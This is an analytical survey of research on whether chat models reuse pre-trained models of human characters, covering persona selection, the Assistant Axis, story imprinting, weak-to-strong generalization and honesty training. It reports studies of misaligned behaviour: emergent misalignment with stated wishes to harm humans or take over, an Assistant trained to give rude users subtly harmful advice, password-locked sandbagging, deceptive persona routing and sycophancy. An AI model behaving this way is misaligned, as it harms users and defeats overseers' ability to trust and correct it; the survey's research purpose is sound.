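Language models can fail to use a prediction about another agent even when they can state it correctly. *SimpleToM* (2024) tests *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others believe or want, with short stories in which somebody doesn't know something relevant. Some questions are about the person's mental state. Others require the model to use what it inferred about that state to predict what the person will do or judge whether an action was reasonable.

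Suppose an umbrella in a shop is broken inside its sealed sleeve, and Ann takes it to the till. A model might correctly answer that Ann doesn't know about the damage but then predict that she will complain instead of paying. *SimpleToM* reports a "jarring gap" of this kind in the leading models of 2024, though the results differed greatly between types of story.

A failure on the second question doesn't show that the model lacks a representation of Ann's beliefs. As with the two-step questions discussed earlier, the model may compute what Ann knows, but too late for the next step to use or in a form that step can't use. The model could also rely on a shortcut, such as assuming that people usually complain about broken goods.

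In *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) use a test that is closer to planning, because the model has to choose its own actions. They distinguish *literal* theory of mind, which is about predicting other agents, from *functional* theory of mind, which is about acting well with them. They had language models play *matrix games* with partners that followed very simple strategies. In these games, both players choose an option and a table gives the payoff for each combination.

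Suppose, for example, that a model plays rock, paper, scissors against a partner who always plays rock. If the model uses its prediction of the partner's next move, it should always play paper and win every round. If it ignores the prediction and chooses at random, it will win only a third of the time, even if it answers "rock" whenever it is asked what the partner will do next.

Riemer and colleagues found that models could act quite poorly when they predicted well, and could act well when they predicted poorly. The second finding means that good play alone doesn't show that a model uses its predictions. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, a model could beat a partner who always plays rock by repeating whatever won the last round, without predicting the partner's next move.

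The models may have a single prediction function that some prompts select more reliably than others, although these results resemble a double dissociation between two separate functions. A direct question about the partner calls for that function more obviously than a request for a move does. The models might also make the prediction in both cases, but another learned tendency might determine their moves, as happens with Leela in the forgotten puzzles.

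The models in these two studies are much weaker than the leading models of 2026. The leading models usually reason in writing, so they can read their own prediction before they choose a move, though they may still fail to act on it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, still lists as a criticism of theory-of-mind tests the mismatch between what models predict and how they act. It also describes a test in which models write down a character's thoughts before each line of dialogue. Even strong models did worse than people on this test, particularly at understanding false beliefs. *EnactToM* (2026) is a newer benchmark of functional theory of mind for agents that have to act in an environment.

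An intervention could provide better evidence of whether a model uses its predictions than higher scores on such benchmarks, which would not settle the question. In the rock, paper, scissors example, an experimenter could find the activation that represents the partner's next move and change it from "rock" to "scissors". A model that uses the prediction should switch from paper to rock. If it keeps playing paper, its choice probably depends on something else.

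## Whether AI assistants draw on models of human characters

A chat model such as Claude or ChatGPT gives advice, writes code and carries out tasks by producing the words of a character, the *Assistant*. Developers format each conversation as a dialogue between a user and the Assistant, and the model writes the Assistant's next turn. The model learned to continue dialogues between people in pre-training, so it may produce the Assistant's replies with the functions it uses to predict people. Alternatively, it may use new functions that it learned in post-training.

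### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that chat models mostly use what they learned about people and characters. The three researchers work at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. They call any character that a language model can simulate a *persona*, and they make two claims:

1. In pre-training, a language model learns to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems.
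2. Post-training refines the model's version of one persona, the Assistant. The Assistant's traits then largely determine how the chat model behaves.

This view takes Andreas's claim that language models represent the agents whose text they predict and applies it to chat models. The rival account is that the model learns the Assistant from scratch, and that the Assistant's behaviour and internal representations are unrelated to those of the people in the training text. Networks can learn to act without human examples. Some started from random weights and learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning alone.

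Marks and colleagues expect reuse because it is an easy way to fit the post-training data. A network that can simulate people with many different goals already has a general way of producing goal-directed behaviour, and developers reward replies like those a helpful, knowledgeable person would give. The researchers compare this to evolution adapting the same forelimb bones for different purposes in different animals. Christiano makes a similar argument about the human simulator, but he tried to count the bits that reuse would save.

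The expectation is weaker if post-training teaches a model a lot of new things, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes (Guo et al., 2025) and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch (Donoway et al., 2025).

Chat models sometimes describe themselves as if they were human. When someone asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model that ran a vending machine business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer. Marks and colleagues infer that these models draw on human personas when they simulate the Assistant. The sugar example is weak evidence, because people usually write about human biology in the first person and a model could have learned the phrasing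 from them. The blazer claim is harder to explain that way.

### Shared traits or shared responses

The Assistant could draw on models of human characters to a greater or lesser extent. The network might use only the same representations of traits for both. For example, one internal direction could represent sarcasm both in a character from a novel and in the Assistant, while separate weights determine what each of them says. Alternatively, the network could use an entire model of a human to determine what the Assistant says.

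In the shop example, a shared vocabulary would let a network represent both Ann and the Assistant as thrifty. If the Assistant used the network's model of Ann, it would also turn down the same items at the same prices as Ann. So changing a trait should alter the general character of the Assistant's replies, whereas changing the model of a person should alter its replies to particular situations to match what the model now predicts for that person.

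### Traits and emotions before and after post-training

Researchers often look for traits with a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that breaks activations down into many *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. Marks and colleagues report that an autoencoder trained on a pre-trained model usually works well on the post-trained version too. In one study they cite, fewer than 1% of the features were specific to the post-trained model. They also cite Templeton and colleagues (2024), who found features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm that were active when people in ordinary text showed these traits. Adding one of these features to a chat model's activations made the Assistant show that trait.

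Research on emotions gives a similar result. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) extracted *emotion vectors* from stories about human characters. These vectors predicted the Assistant's preferences, and intervening with them changed those preferences. A representation of emotion in human characters can therefore influence the Assistant's choices. The model may still use separate functions to work out how a character would feel about an event and how the Assistant would respond to it.

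In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) compared three language models with their post-trained versions. He wrote 96 short scenes that convey an emotion without naming it, such as a table set for two with an untouched plate and an urn. For each model, he trained probes to distinguish these scenes from neutral ones and to identify which of eight emotions they conveyed. He scored the probes by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

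All the models scored at least 0.999 at telling emotional scenes from neutral ones. Post-training made little difference to how well the probes identified the emotion:

| Model | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.954 | 0.933 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.988 | 0.981 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.989 | 0.987 |

Keeman concludes that pre-training creates the representations of emotion and post-training only reorganises them, as the persona selection model predicts. But he trained separate probes for each model, so their scores show that the information is present before and after post-training, not that it has the same form. The probes also detect the emotion in a scene rather than the Assistant's own. A better test of reuse would be to apply a probe from the pre-trained model to the post-trained one, then intervene along the same direction while the Assistant replies.

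### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, examined how the Assistant's representation compares with those of other characters. They studied three chat models with 27 to 70 billion parameters:

1. Tell the model to play each of 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard or a ghost. Ask it 240 questions under each of five prompts for the role.
2. Keep the answers in which the model takes on the role, and average their activations to get a vector for that role.
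3. Average the activations from the model's answers as its usual Assistant.
4. Subtract the average of the role vectors from the Assistant's average. The result is the *Assistant Axis*.

The researchers also found the main direction along which the role vectors differ, without using the Assistant's activations. In all three models, it ran from fantastical or dramatic characters to roles such as analyst and reviewer. The Assistant was near the analyst end.

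Moving activations along the axis changes which character the model plays. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen 3 32B to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally replied that it was Qwen, a language model. After they steered it away from the Assistant, it called itself Alex Carter and claimed more than a decade of experience.

The researchers also kept the model's activations from moving too far from the Assistant. If h is the activation at a layer, v is the axis and τ is a minimum value, the rule is

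h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far h lies along v. If v has length 1, τ is 5 and h lies at 3, the rule adds 2v. If h is already at 5 or above, it changes nothing. Applying the rule at several layers cut harmful responses to prompts that assigned a dangerous persona by nearly 60%, without reducing overall performance on four tests of ability.

Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis exists before post-training by taking it from two chat models and adding it to the activations of related pre-trained models. They gave these models openings to complete, such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". With the axis added, the models more often described supportive professionals, such as therapists and consultants, and friendly or helpful traits, and less often mentioned religious or spiritual purposes. They conclude that the axis mainly comes from helpful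 human characters and becomes associated with AI in post-training.

The experiment shows that a direction characteristic of the Assistant already has a related meaning in the pre-trained model. This is causal evidence that the pre-trained model and the Assistant share representations of traits, but one direction contains too little information to specify how a person would respond to different situations. Lu and colleagues also found that "angel" and "demon" lie about equally far from the Assistant, though the demon gives harmful answers more often, so the model must represent the difference between them elsewhere.

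### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on one kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to respond to simple coding tasks with insecure code. The models then expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

Marks and colleagues explain it by treating each training example as evidence about the Assistant's character. Let x be the request, y the reply and z a kind of character. In the simplest version, the model updates its estimate of the character by Bayes' rule:

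P(z | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, z) P(z).

Suppose, with made-up figures, that a model assigns a 1% probability to the Assistant being malicious and 99% to its being well-meaning. A malicious programmer inserts a security flaw half the time, while a well-meaning one does so by accident 0.5% of the time. After one reply with a security flaw, the two possibilities have weights of 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 and 0.99 × 0.005 ≈ 0.005, so the probability of malice rises to about 50%. A malicious character would also behave badly in conversations unrelated to code.

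Now suppose that the user explicitly asks for insecure code, and both kinds of programmer supply it 90% of the time. The reply is then no evidence of malice, so the probability of malice stays at 1%. This would explain why *inoculation prompting* works (Wichers et al., 2025; Tan et al., 2025). When the training prompts requested the insecure code, training on the same replies no longer made the model broadly misaligned. Marks et al. compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which doesn't teach the child to bully.

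Inoculation prompting might also work without the model inferring anything about character. A model that already follows instructions needs to change little to write insecure code on request, so the training may have less effect on its other behaviour. Marks and colleagues themselves think the evidence is too weak to support a strict view of fine-tuning as Bayesian updating.

Evidence from inside the models supports a role for character traits. Marks and colleagues describe a 2025 study of GPT-4o in which Wang and colleagues found features that became more active in emergently misaligned models. Adjusting the most influential of these, the "toxic persona" feature, could increase or suppress the misaligned behaviour. This feature was also active on quotes from morally questionable characters in pre-training documents.

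In *Persona vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues identified similar directions for other traits, including evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Both prompts and fine-tuning could move a model along these directions.

The toxic persona feature is strong evidence that fine-tuning changed the Assistant through a representation that the network also uses for human characters. However, strengthening a general trait could produce many kinds of bad behaviour without the network using a detailed model of how any malicious person would respond. Reuse may also be less common than these findings suggest. Marks and colleagues point out that reused representations may be easier to interpret than those learned in post-training, so researchers would find them more often.

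### Teaching the Assistant through stories

*Story Imprinting*, from September 2026, tests whether changing how human characters respond also changes the Assistant. The researchers wrote thousands of short stories with the help of language models, first generating a dialogue between two people and then adding narration. In most experiments, each fine-tuning example paired a user's request for a story with a reply containing the whole story.

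In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories in which one character asked another for advice on an everyday matter. In the benign stories, both stayed polite and the advice was good. In the sabotage stories, the person seeking help suddenly insulted the helper, who stayed friendly but began to give subtly harmful advice. Of the 6,000 stories, 0, 100 or 2,000 involved sabotage.

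They then tested the Assistant in ordinary conversations on topics such as medicine, finance and home safety. An AI system played the user and either stayed polite or became insulting partway through. In one conversation, the Assistant gave safe advice about a circuit breaker that kept tripping, but after an insult it recommended bypassing the breaker.

| Training | Harmful advice to polite users | Harmful advice to rude users |
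|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0% | 0.3% |
| 6,000 benign stories | 0% | 0.9% |
| 5,900 benign and 100 sabotage stories | 0% | 16% |

With 2,000 sabotage stories, the Assistant sabotaged rude users even more often. The researchers found the same pattern in Kimi-K2.6, another language model, although its rate of harmful advice to rude users was well above zero even without sabotage stories. In the conversations they read, Kimi seemed to treat the insult as a rejection of its advice and reversed that advice. To check whether a similar tendency explained GPT-4.1's results, they also tested that model with a fixed set of user messages and found a similar pattern.

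The Assistant sabotaged only users who insulted it, so it had learned more than a general tendency to give bad advice. It also applied this rule to situations that did not appear in the stories. The model transferred a specific response to a specific situation from human characters to the Assistant, not just a shared trait such as malice.

### Preferences shown only by body language

In another experiment, the stories conveyed a helper's preferences only through narration. One helper's fingers paused when someone mentioned a spreadsheet function, while another's rested on the keyboard like a pianist's. Both gave correct, friendly advice without stating a preference. Each helper seemed to like either spreadsheets or giving emotional support, and to dislike the other.

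After fine-tuning Kimi-K2.6 on 4,000 stories of one type, the researchers asked the Assistant to choose between tasks:

| Stories | Spreadsheets over emotional support | Logic puzzles over comforting entertainment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| No preference shown | 43% | 36% |
| Helpers seem to like spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Helpers seem to dislike spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

The helpers in the stories never chose a task, so the Assistant was not copying their choices. The model might have inferred what the helpers liked and given the Assistant the same preferences. It could also have learned a simpler association between spreadsheets and pleasant or unpleasant descriptions, without attributing a preference to any character.

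### Which characters have the most influence

The researchers combined two sets of 4,000 stories to test whether the type of character matters. In one set, when someone told a helpful character not to do something, the character began talking about bees. In the other, a dismissive character responded to the same trigger by talking about crows. The researchers also ran the experiment with bees and crows swapped, in case one was easier to learn.

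After this training, Kimi-K2.6 displayed the helpful character's quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. When the other character was polite but asked for help instead of giving it, the Assistant adopted the helper's quirk about 30% of the time and the help-seeker's about 20%. The paper calls this greater influence of characters similar to the Assistant the *affinity effect*.

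The model had learned both quirks. When the researchers told it to be dismissive, it mostly showed the dismissive character's quirk. A pre-trained model fine-tuned on the stories behaved largely the same way when example dialogues led it to adopt a helpful or dismissive persona. A word-level rule such as "after 'don't', mention bees" could not explain why the quirk depended on the persona.

The researchers then used the affinity effect to learn which people the Assistant resembles. They wrote stories with a blank for the name of the helper's university, which appeared on objects such as cups or sweatshirts, so that they could change only the name. After fine-tuning on these stories, GPT-4.1 showed the quirk of helpers from elite universities, such as Stanford and Harvard, in 49.6% of conversations, compared with 21.7% for helpers from less prestigious universities.

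Beliefs transferred too. In some stories, people at elite universities argued for putting future generations first, and people at other universities argued for helping those alive today. After training on these stories, GPT-4.1 favoured future generations in 54.8% of its free-form answers, compared with 21.1% when the researchers swapped the universities and 27.5% when they assigned them at random. In choices between charities, however, training on the randomly assigned stories raised the share of future-focused choices from 16.3% to 69.2%. The share was only slightly higher, at 71.8%, when elite characters held the future-focused view, and was 44.8% when they held the opposite view.

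The model may simply defer to prestigious sources, though the paper cites earlier work in which a source's credibility had little effect on what models came to believe. The Assistant may also resemble graduates of elite universities because it is an expert on many subjects. Or representing the Assistant as such a person may have improved its performance in post-training.

### Whether the stories contradict persona selection

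The researchers argue that their results may conflict with the persona selection model. A story about two people is not direct evidence of the Assistant's character, as insecure code in the Assistant's own reply would be. Pre-training is also unlikely to have produced a persona that talks about bees whenever somebody tells it not to do something, so fine-tuning could hardly have selected one.

They propose that the model instead matches internal states. Fine-tuning teaches the model to go from its internal state just after the trigger in a story to the behaviour that follows. In a conversation, the model produces the same behaviour if its state after the trigger is similar enough to its state in the story. A helpful character leads to a state closer to the Assistant's than a dismissive one does. Whether the character is human or an AI seems to matter less, since stories about AI characters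 did not influence the Assistant significantly more than stories about human characters in preliminary tests.

These results conflict most clearly with the idea that fine-tuning only selects among existing personas, and are easier to reconcile with reuse. If the Assistant uses the network's model of how helpful people respond, then teaching the network that helpful people talk about bees should make the Assistant talk about bees too. Unusual errors like this one also make good tests for reuse.

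But the stories do not fully pass that test, because in most of the experiments the model produced them in the Assistant's turn, so training could have changed the Assistant directly as well as the human characters. Fine-tuning a pre-trained model on stories without the chat format avoided this problem and largely reproduced the affinity effect, although the transfer was much weaker when the researchers mixed in data resembling ordinary pre-training text. Even so, the experiments show only that human characters and the Assistant can share newly learned responses. To test whether the Assistant's ordinary replies depend on an existing internal model of humans, researchers would have to edit that internal model without training on new stories, then see which replies change.

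### An Assistant core that story characters lack

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Are My Names* that a chat model largely keeps using the Assistant's features when it role-plays someone else, but not when it writes about characters in a story. If the Assistant were a character like any other, the model might stop using those features in role-play too.

The researchers gave the small chat model Gemma-3-4B emotional messages and recorded its features as it responded. It replied either as the Assistant or as one of four personas: a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog. In a third setting, it wrote stories about other characters. To identify what a feature did, they amplified or suppressed it and looked at how the text changed.

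At the three layers studied, the Assistant shared 30, 44 and 24 features with the role-play personas, but only 1, 7 and 4 with the story characters. One feature, which made the model validate the user's emotions, was active in at least 99.5% of responses from the Assistant and from each persona. The features for the Assistant's traits and identity were active in at most 2.2% of the stories, with one exception in an early layer.

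Two other features were common in role-play and requested stories but rare in the Assistant's replies. Suppressing them made the model write like the Assistant trying to play a character, rather than as the character. Danilov and colleagues conclude that role-play adds an immersive state and character-specific features to an Assistant core, whereas story characters lack that core.

This is evidence against treating the Assistant and story characters as interchangeable personas, but it doesn't show that they have little in common. The researchers discarded features that were about equally active in all the settings, which would include any trait features the model uses to represent every character. In role-play, the model also replies to an emotional user, as the Assistant does, while no user addresses the characters in a story. The feature for validating emotions may therefore belong to that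 situation rather than to the Assistant. The study used different characters in role-play and in stories, and comparing the same janitor in both would reduce these problems.

The result is compatible with story imprinting, because a helpful person in a story can resemble the Assistant in some respects without sharing the features that mark it as an AI assistant.

### What post-training does to models of people

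If post-training only selected a persona, a chat model should still be able to simulate other people when asked. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, argue that it loses some of this flexibility. They describe predicting a person's next message u in a dialogue c as a sum over possible speakers z:

p(u | c) = Σ p(u | c, z) p(z | c).

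p(z | c) is the probability of each kind of speaker z, given the dialogue so far, c, and p(u | c, z) is the probability that such a speaker would write u next. A pre-trained model can use the dialogue to infer who is speaking. Kang and colleagues argue that in a post-trained model, the speaker's personality depends much less on the dialogue, because developers have trained the model to use one consistent voice.

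One study compared seven pre-trained models with their post-trained versions on conversations from five sources. The pre-trained models predicted real people's messages about as well as their own. The post-trained models predicted their own messages very well and people's messages much less well. A combined method, in which a pre-trained model writes several messages and a post-trained model chooses one, gave the best overall accuracy and diversity.

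Post-training may have damaged the models of people themselves, p(u | c, z), or only the ability to select the right one, p(z | c), and the comparison cannot distinguish the two. Only damage to the models themselves would count against the idea that chat models retain the human models they learned in pre-training. Part of the difference may also come from the prompts, because the post-trained models received an explicit instruction to simulate the user, while the pre-trained ones continued the dialogue.

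Marks and colleagues report an observation that supports the view that the problem is one of selection. When they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without using the usual chat format, it continued the text as if the request were part of a computer file, much as a pre-trained model might. Post-training had therefore not made it respond as the Assistant in every context.

### Whether anything beyond the persona drives behaviour

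Even if a chat model uses models of humans to produce the Assistant's replies, something else in the network could influence the chat model's behaviour. Marks and colleagues describe several possibilities.

On the *shoggoth* view, named after a fictional alien creature, the language model has goals of its own and plays the Assistant only as a mask, which it could drop in an unfamiliar situation. On the *operating system* view, the network only runs the simulation, so any goals belong to the simulated characters. An intermediate view is that post-training might create a simple *router* that selects which persona to use.

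A router that switches between personas could make a chat model deceptive even if none of the personas lies. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, and Bob would honestly say that he doesn't know. Studying either persona alone would not reveal the deception in the second case, because it results from the switch.

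Another persona could also be playing the Assistant, as an actor plays a part. Or the model might simulate a story in which a helpful assistant later becomes corrupt, even though nothing in the Assistant's current character suggests this.

In an experiment by Marks and colleagues, the Assistant's preferences affected text that the Assistant doesn't write. A user message says that a coin flip will decide whether the Assistant solves a probability problem or helps to poison a city's water supply, and breaks off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the message with the outcome that led to the probability problem 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, it consistently favoured the task that the Assistant prefers, while the pre-trained model usually gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

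The shoggoth view is that the network itself has acquired preferences like the Assistant's. On the operating system view, the Assistant's traits have affected how the model predicts other speakers. The model could also have learned to predict stories that turn out as the Assistant would prefer. Marks and colleagues do not think such observations settle the question. They expect that much more post-training could allow the network to develop goals outside any persona, but they did not find their account less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

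An experimenter could narrow the possibilities by steering Claude away from the Assistant persona and repeating the coin flip. If the bias disappeared, it would probably depend on the Assistant's traits. If the bias remained while the model's other Assistant-like behaviour disappeared, something outside the persona would be a more likely cause. Telling the model to play another character would be a weaker test, because role-play can leave much of the Assistant active.

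## Whether systems trained on human judgements predict the judge

A network that learns from people's answers could repeat their mistakes even when its world model contains the truth. Christiano's bit count and the theorem by Friedl and colleagues give reasons to expect this, but neither predicts how often it happens. Experimenters can test for it with questions that the network could answer correctly but its human labellers would get wrong.

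A network may repeat its *judge's* mistakes for at least three reasons. It may use a model of the judge, the person or system whose answers or ratings it learned from. It may tend to agree with any opinion in the prompt, whoever the judge is. Or it may have learned a shortcut, such as preferring long answers, that happens to produce the same mistakes. Only the first would be reuse of a model of human behaviour.

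### Questions about French

In 2021, Christiano proposed an experiment with a language model that has learned to predict English and French text without a large set of translations. Developers who speak only English want it to answer questions about French sentences. They can check its answers about grammar against a textbook and word meanings against a dictionary, but they can't check its answers about tone. They therefore fine-tune the model on grammar and word meanings, then ask it about tone. Bilingual speakers grade its answers about tone.

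The model must know something about tone, because tone helps it to predict the next word. A wrong answer would therefore suggest that the model doesn't report what it knows. Suppose a French speaker looks at a mess and says "C'est du propre!" The words mean roughly "That's clean", but the speaker is disgusted. The model might describe the speaker's tone in several ways:

- "Disgusted" would mean that the model reports what it knows.
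- "Pleased" is what an English speaker with a dictionary would conclude. A human simulator would give this answer, but so would a model that used literal meaning as a shortcut.
- "*Propre* means clean" would mean that the model treats every question as a request for a definition.

Christiano did not expect models like GPT-3 to become human simulators. If they answered the questions about tone well, he would see human simulation as the main remaining reason to doubt that honesty generalises. If they answered badly, researchers would have ordinary failures to study first, so a low score alone would not be evidence of a human simulator. A human simulator should make the particular mistakes that the developers would make.

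He guessed that the basic version would fail, and suggested also rewarding answers about tone that at least look plausible to an English speaker. This would rule out replies like the definition of *propre*, and telling the truth might then be the easiest way to pass. One reader thought a negative result was more than 80% likely, and argued that rewarding plausible answers usually produces ones that are plausible but wrong.

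No one appears to have published this exact experiment. French would be a poor choice for current models, which have been trained on many French translations and explanations of the language. Christiano had a similar concern about GPT-3, because its training text contained honest answers to such questions but few convincing false ones. He suggested instead using a network that plays Go and asking it to explain the game.

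### Models that give Bob's answers

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to make a particular character's mistakes. They fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, producing 96 models. The training answer was correct when the prompt contained the name "Alice", but followed a rule that led to systematic errors when it contained "Bob". For example, Bob thinks a region's most populous city is its capital, and he accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

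The researchers then trained linear probes on activations from Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. With Alice, the truth and the model's answer are the same, so a probe could learn to detect either. On Bob's prompts, probes in the middle layers usually still indicated the truth, but those in later layers sometimes matched the model's wrong answer.

Mallen and colleagues compared the probes' scores with a floor, the score of a probe trained on Bob's answers, and a ceiling, the score of one trained on the truth. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between floor and ceiling. When they trained the probes only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest, the best method still recovered 75% of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

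For sums, the model has to work out the right answer before it can apply Bob's rule, but other rules don't require this. In one set of questions, the model has to decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and Bob's answer depends only on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never". The best probing method still recovered 86% of the gap on Bob's hard questions in this set, so these models represented the right answer even though they didn't need it to apply Bob's rule.

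These models behave like human simulators, but they are not evidence that a network reuses a model of humans learned in pre-training, because Bob's rules are arbitrary and the models learned to associate them with his name during fine-tuning. The models also learned from correct answers in Alice's prompts, which may have kept the truth easy to find. A network that had learned only from a mistaken judge might represent the truth less clearly.

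### Strong students and weak supervisors

The errors in another experiment came from a less capable model instead of a fixed rule. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model to stand in for the human judge of a much more capable system:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct answers, then let it label new examples. It is the weak supervisor.
2. Fine-tune a larger model, the strong student, on those labels, including the wrong ones.
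3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find out how well it can do.

They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the model from step 3 scores 90%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of 0.

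The researchers, all at OpenAI, used models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often had a PGR above 0.5. Results were mixed on chess puzzles, and the PGR was only about 0.1 for predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people prefer. The students usually did better than their supervisors but fell well short of what they could do.

The students also copied some errors. Burns and colleagues plotted how often this happened but gave no overall rate. They report that students often agreed with their supervisors on more questions than the supervisors got right. If a supervisor gets 70 out of 100 questions right, a student that copied none of its errors could agree with it on at most 70. A student that agrees on 78 must have copied at least eight of the 30 errors.

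Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them. Copying increased during training. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell, even before the student had seen every example once. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a related theoretical conclusion, that a strong model should not be trained too much on weak labels because it will overfit to them.

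### When the judge is easy to predict

The larger students' resistance to errors is only limited reassurance that models would resist the errors of human judges. As Burns and colleagues point out, pre-training teaches language models to predict people, not small language models. A student that doesn't already have a model of its supervisor has to learn the supervisor's errors from the labels, while one with a good model might copy far more of its judge's errors.

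They tested how much this matters by changing the kind of errors while keeping the number the same. When the errors were random, the student could not predict them and became much more accurate than its labels. When a supervisor used only some of the student's internal features, the student could easily reproduce its answers and improved on them very little. In another test, the labels were wrong on the longest prompts, so the student could predict the errors from prompt length alone, and it learned them especially quickly.

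In the most extreme test, every prompt included the supervisor's opinion, followed by "What do you think?" The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. Adding a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions had raised the PGR to about 0.8 on the original tasks, but in this test the PGR reached only 0.046.

The students could easily have done better, but they learned to repeat the supervisor's answer when it was available. A network with an accurate model of its judge can also get the judge's answer, but it has to compute it. The students did not have to compute the answer, so repeating it was just a shortcut. The experiment therefore shows what may happen once a network has predicted its judge, but not whether training would lead it to make that prediction.

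### Reward models and internet text

A *reward model* scores a model's responses in place of the judge, and developers often train it on human preferences. In *Generalization Analogies*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) trained reward models to decide which of two responses follows an instruction better, then tested them on different kinds of examples. They created 69 of these changes between training and test examples, called *distribution shifts*, mostly with data that ChatGPT wrote at least in part. For each shift, they divided the reward model's accuracy on the new kind of example by the accuracy it could reach after training on that kind. This ratio, called *elicitation*, distinguishes a reward model that fails to use an ability from one that lacks it.

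Some shifts were simply large. For example, a 30-billion-parameter model trained on Python instructions chose the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time. Average elicitation on these shifts was 85%. Other shifts tested for particular mistakes, such as human biases or agreement with a user's opinion, and average elicitation on them was only 53%, roughly what guessing would give. Larger models did better on the first kind of shift but not on the second.

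In one simplified example, the instruction is to name a barking animal without using capital letters, even though a response in capitals would earn $100. Reward models often failed when the wrong response came with such an offer. They also did poorly on questions that tempt people into common misconceptions.

Clymer and colleagues conclude that the reward models favoured responses that resembled internet text over responses that followed the instruction. A person on the internet might well want the $100, but a judge who wanted the instruction followed would not reward the capitals, so the reward models' errors don't match the judge's. The researchers found that reward models typically give higher scores to text that a language model rates as probable, which explains part of the pattern. A language model estimates that probability by predicting what people write, so the reward models may have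 been reusing a prediction of writers in general. They could also have learned to favour probable text as a shortcut, because the better response in training was often the more probable one.

### Training models to be honest

In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether honesty learned on some questions carries over to others. They collected five situations in which one of Anthropic's Claude models gives false answers despite evidence that it knows the correct ones. In one, Claude Sonnet 3.7 answers a multiple-choice question correctly when the purpose is harmless, but incorrectly when the user wants to steal a neighbour's WiFi password.

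The researchers fine-tuned the models to respond honestly to unrelated prompts that encouraged deception, without training them on correct answers to the test questions. This raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and a prompt that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%. More complicated methods, including probes for truth, worked less well than fine-tuning and prompting. The 27% starting rate is not typical of ordinary use, because the researchers chose situations in which the models often gave false answers.

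This resembles Christiano's experiment, since the models were trained on some kinds of question and tested on others. It partly succeeded. Fine-tuning on unrelated data could not have taught the models the missing answers, so it must have made them report more of what they already knew. But a third of the answers were still dishonest, and the improvement doesn't show what caused the dishonesty.

One of the five situations is also a new version of the weak-supervisor problem. Wang and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to imitate a weaker model's maths solutions unless the prompt contained a password. Honesty training improved its solutions to prompts without the password, so part of the lost ability was still accessible. When they let the model write the user's next message, the simulated user pointed out a mistake after 77% of wrong solutions and 40% of correct ones. The model's prediction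 of the user therefore contained some information that its own answer lacked, which is the reverse of what a human simulator would do.

### Agreeing with the user

A model shows *sycophancy* when it agrees with a user against its knowledge. Researchers often attribute this to training on human ratings, because people tend to give higher ratings to responses that agree with them. A sycophantic model may therefore be predicting what the user would like to hear, but it may also be treating the user's opinion as evidence or simply repeating it.

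One way to tell these explanations apart is to vary the user's claimed expertise. A doctor's opinion on a medical question is better evidence than a stranger's, but both presumably believe what they say. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that an opinion from the user reliably triggered sycophancy, while the user's claimed expertise had no reliable effect. This result fits a system that predicts what the user thinks, or agrees out of habit, better than one that carefully weighs evidence. The study's analysis of internal activations used two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

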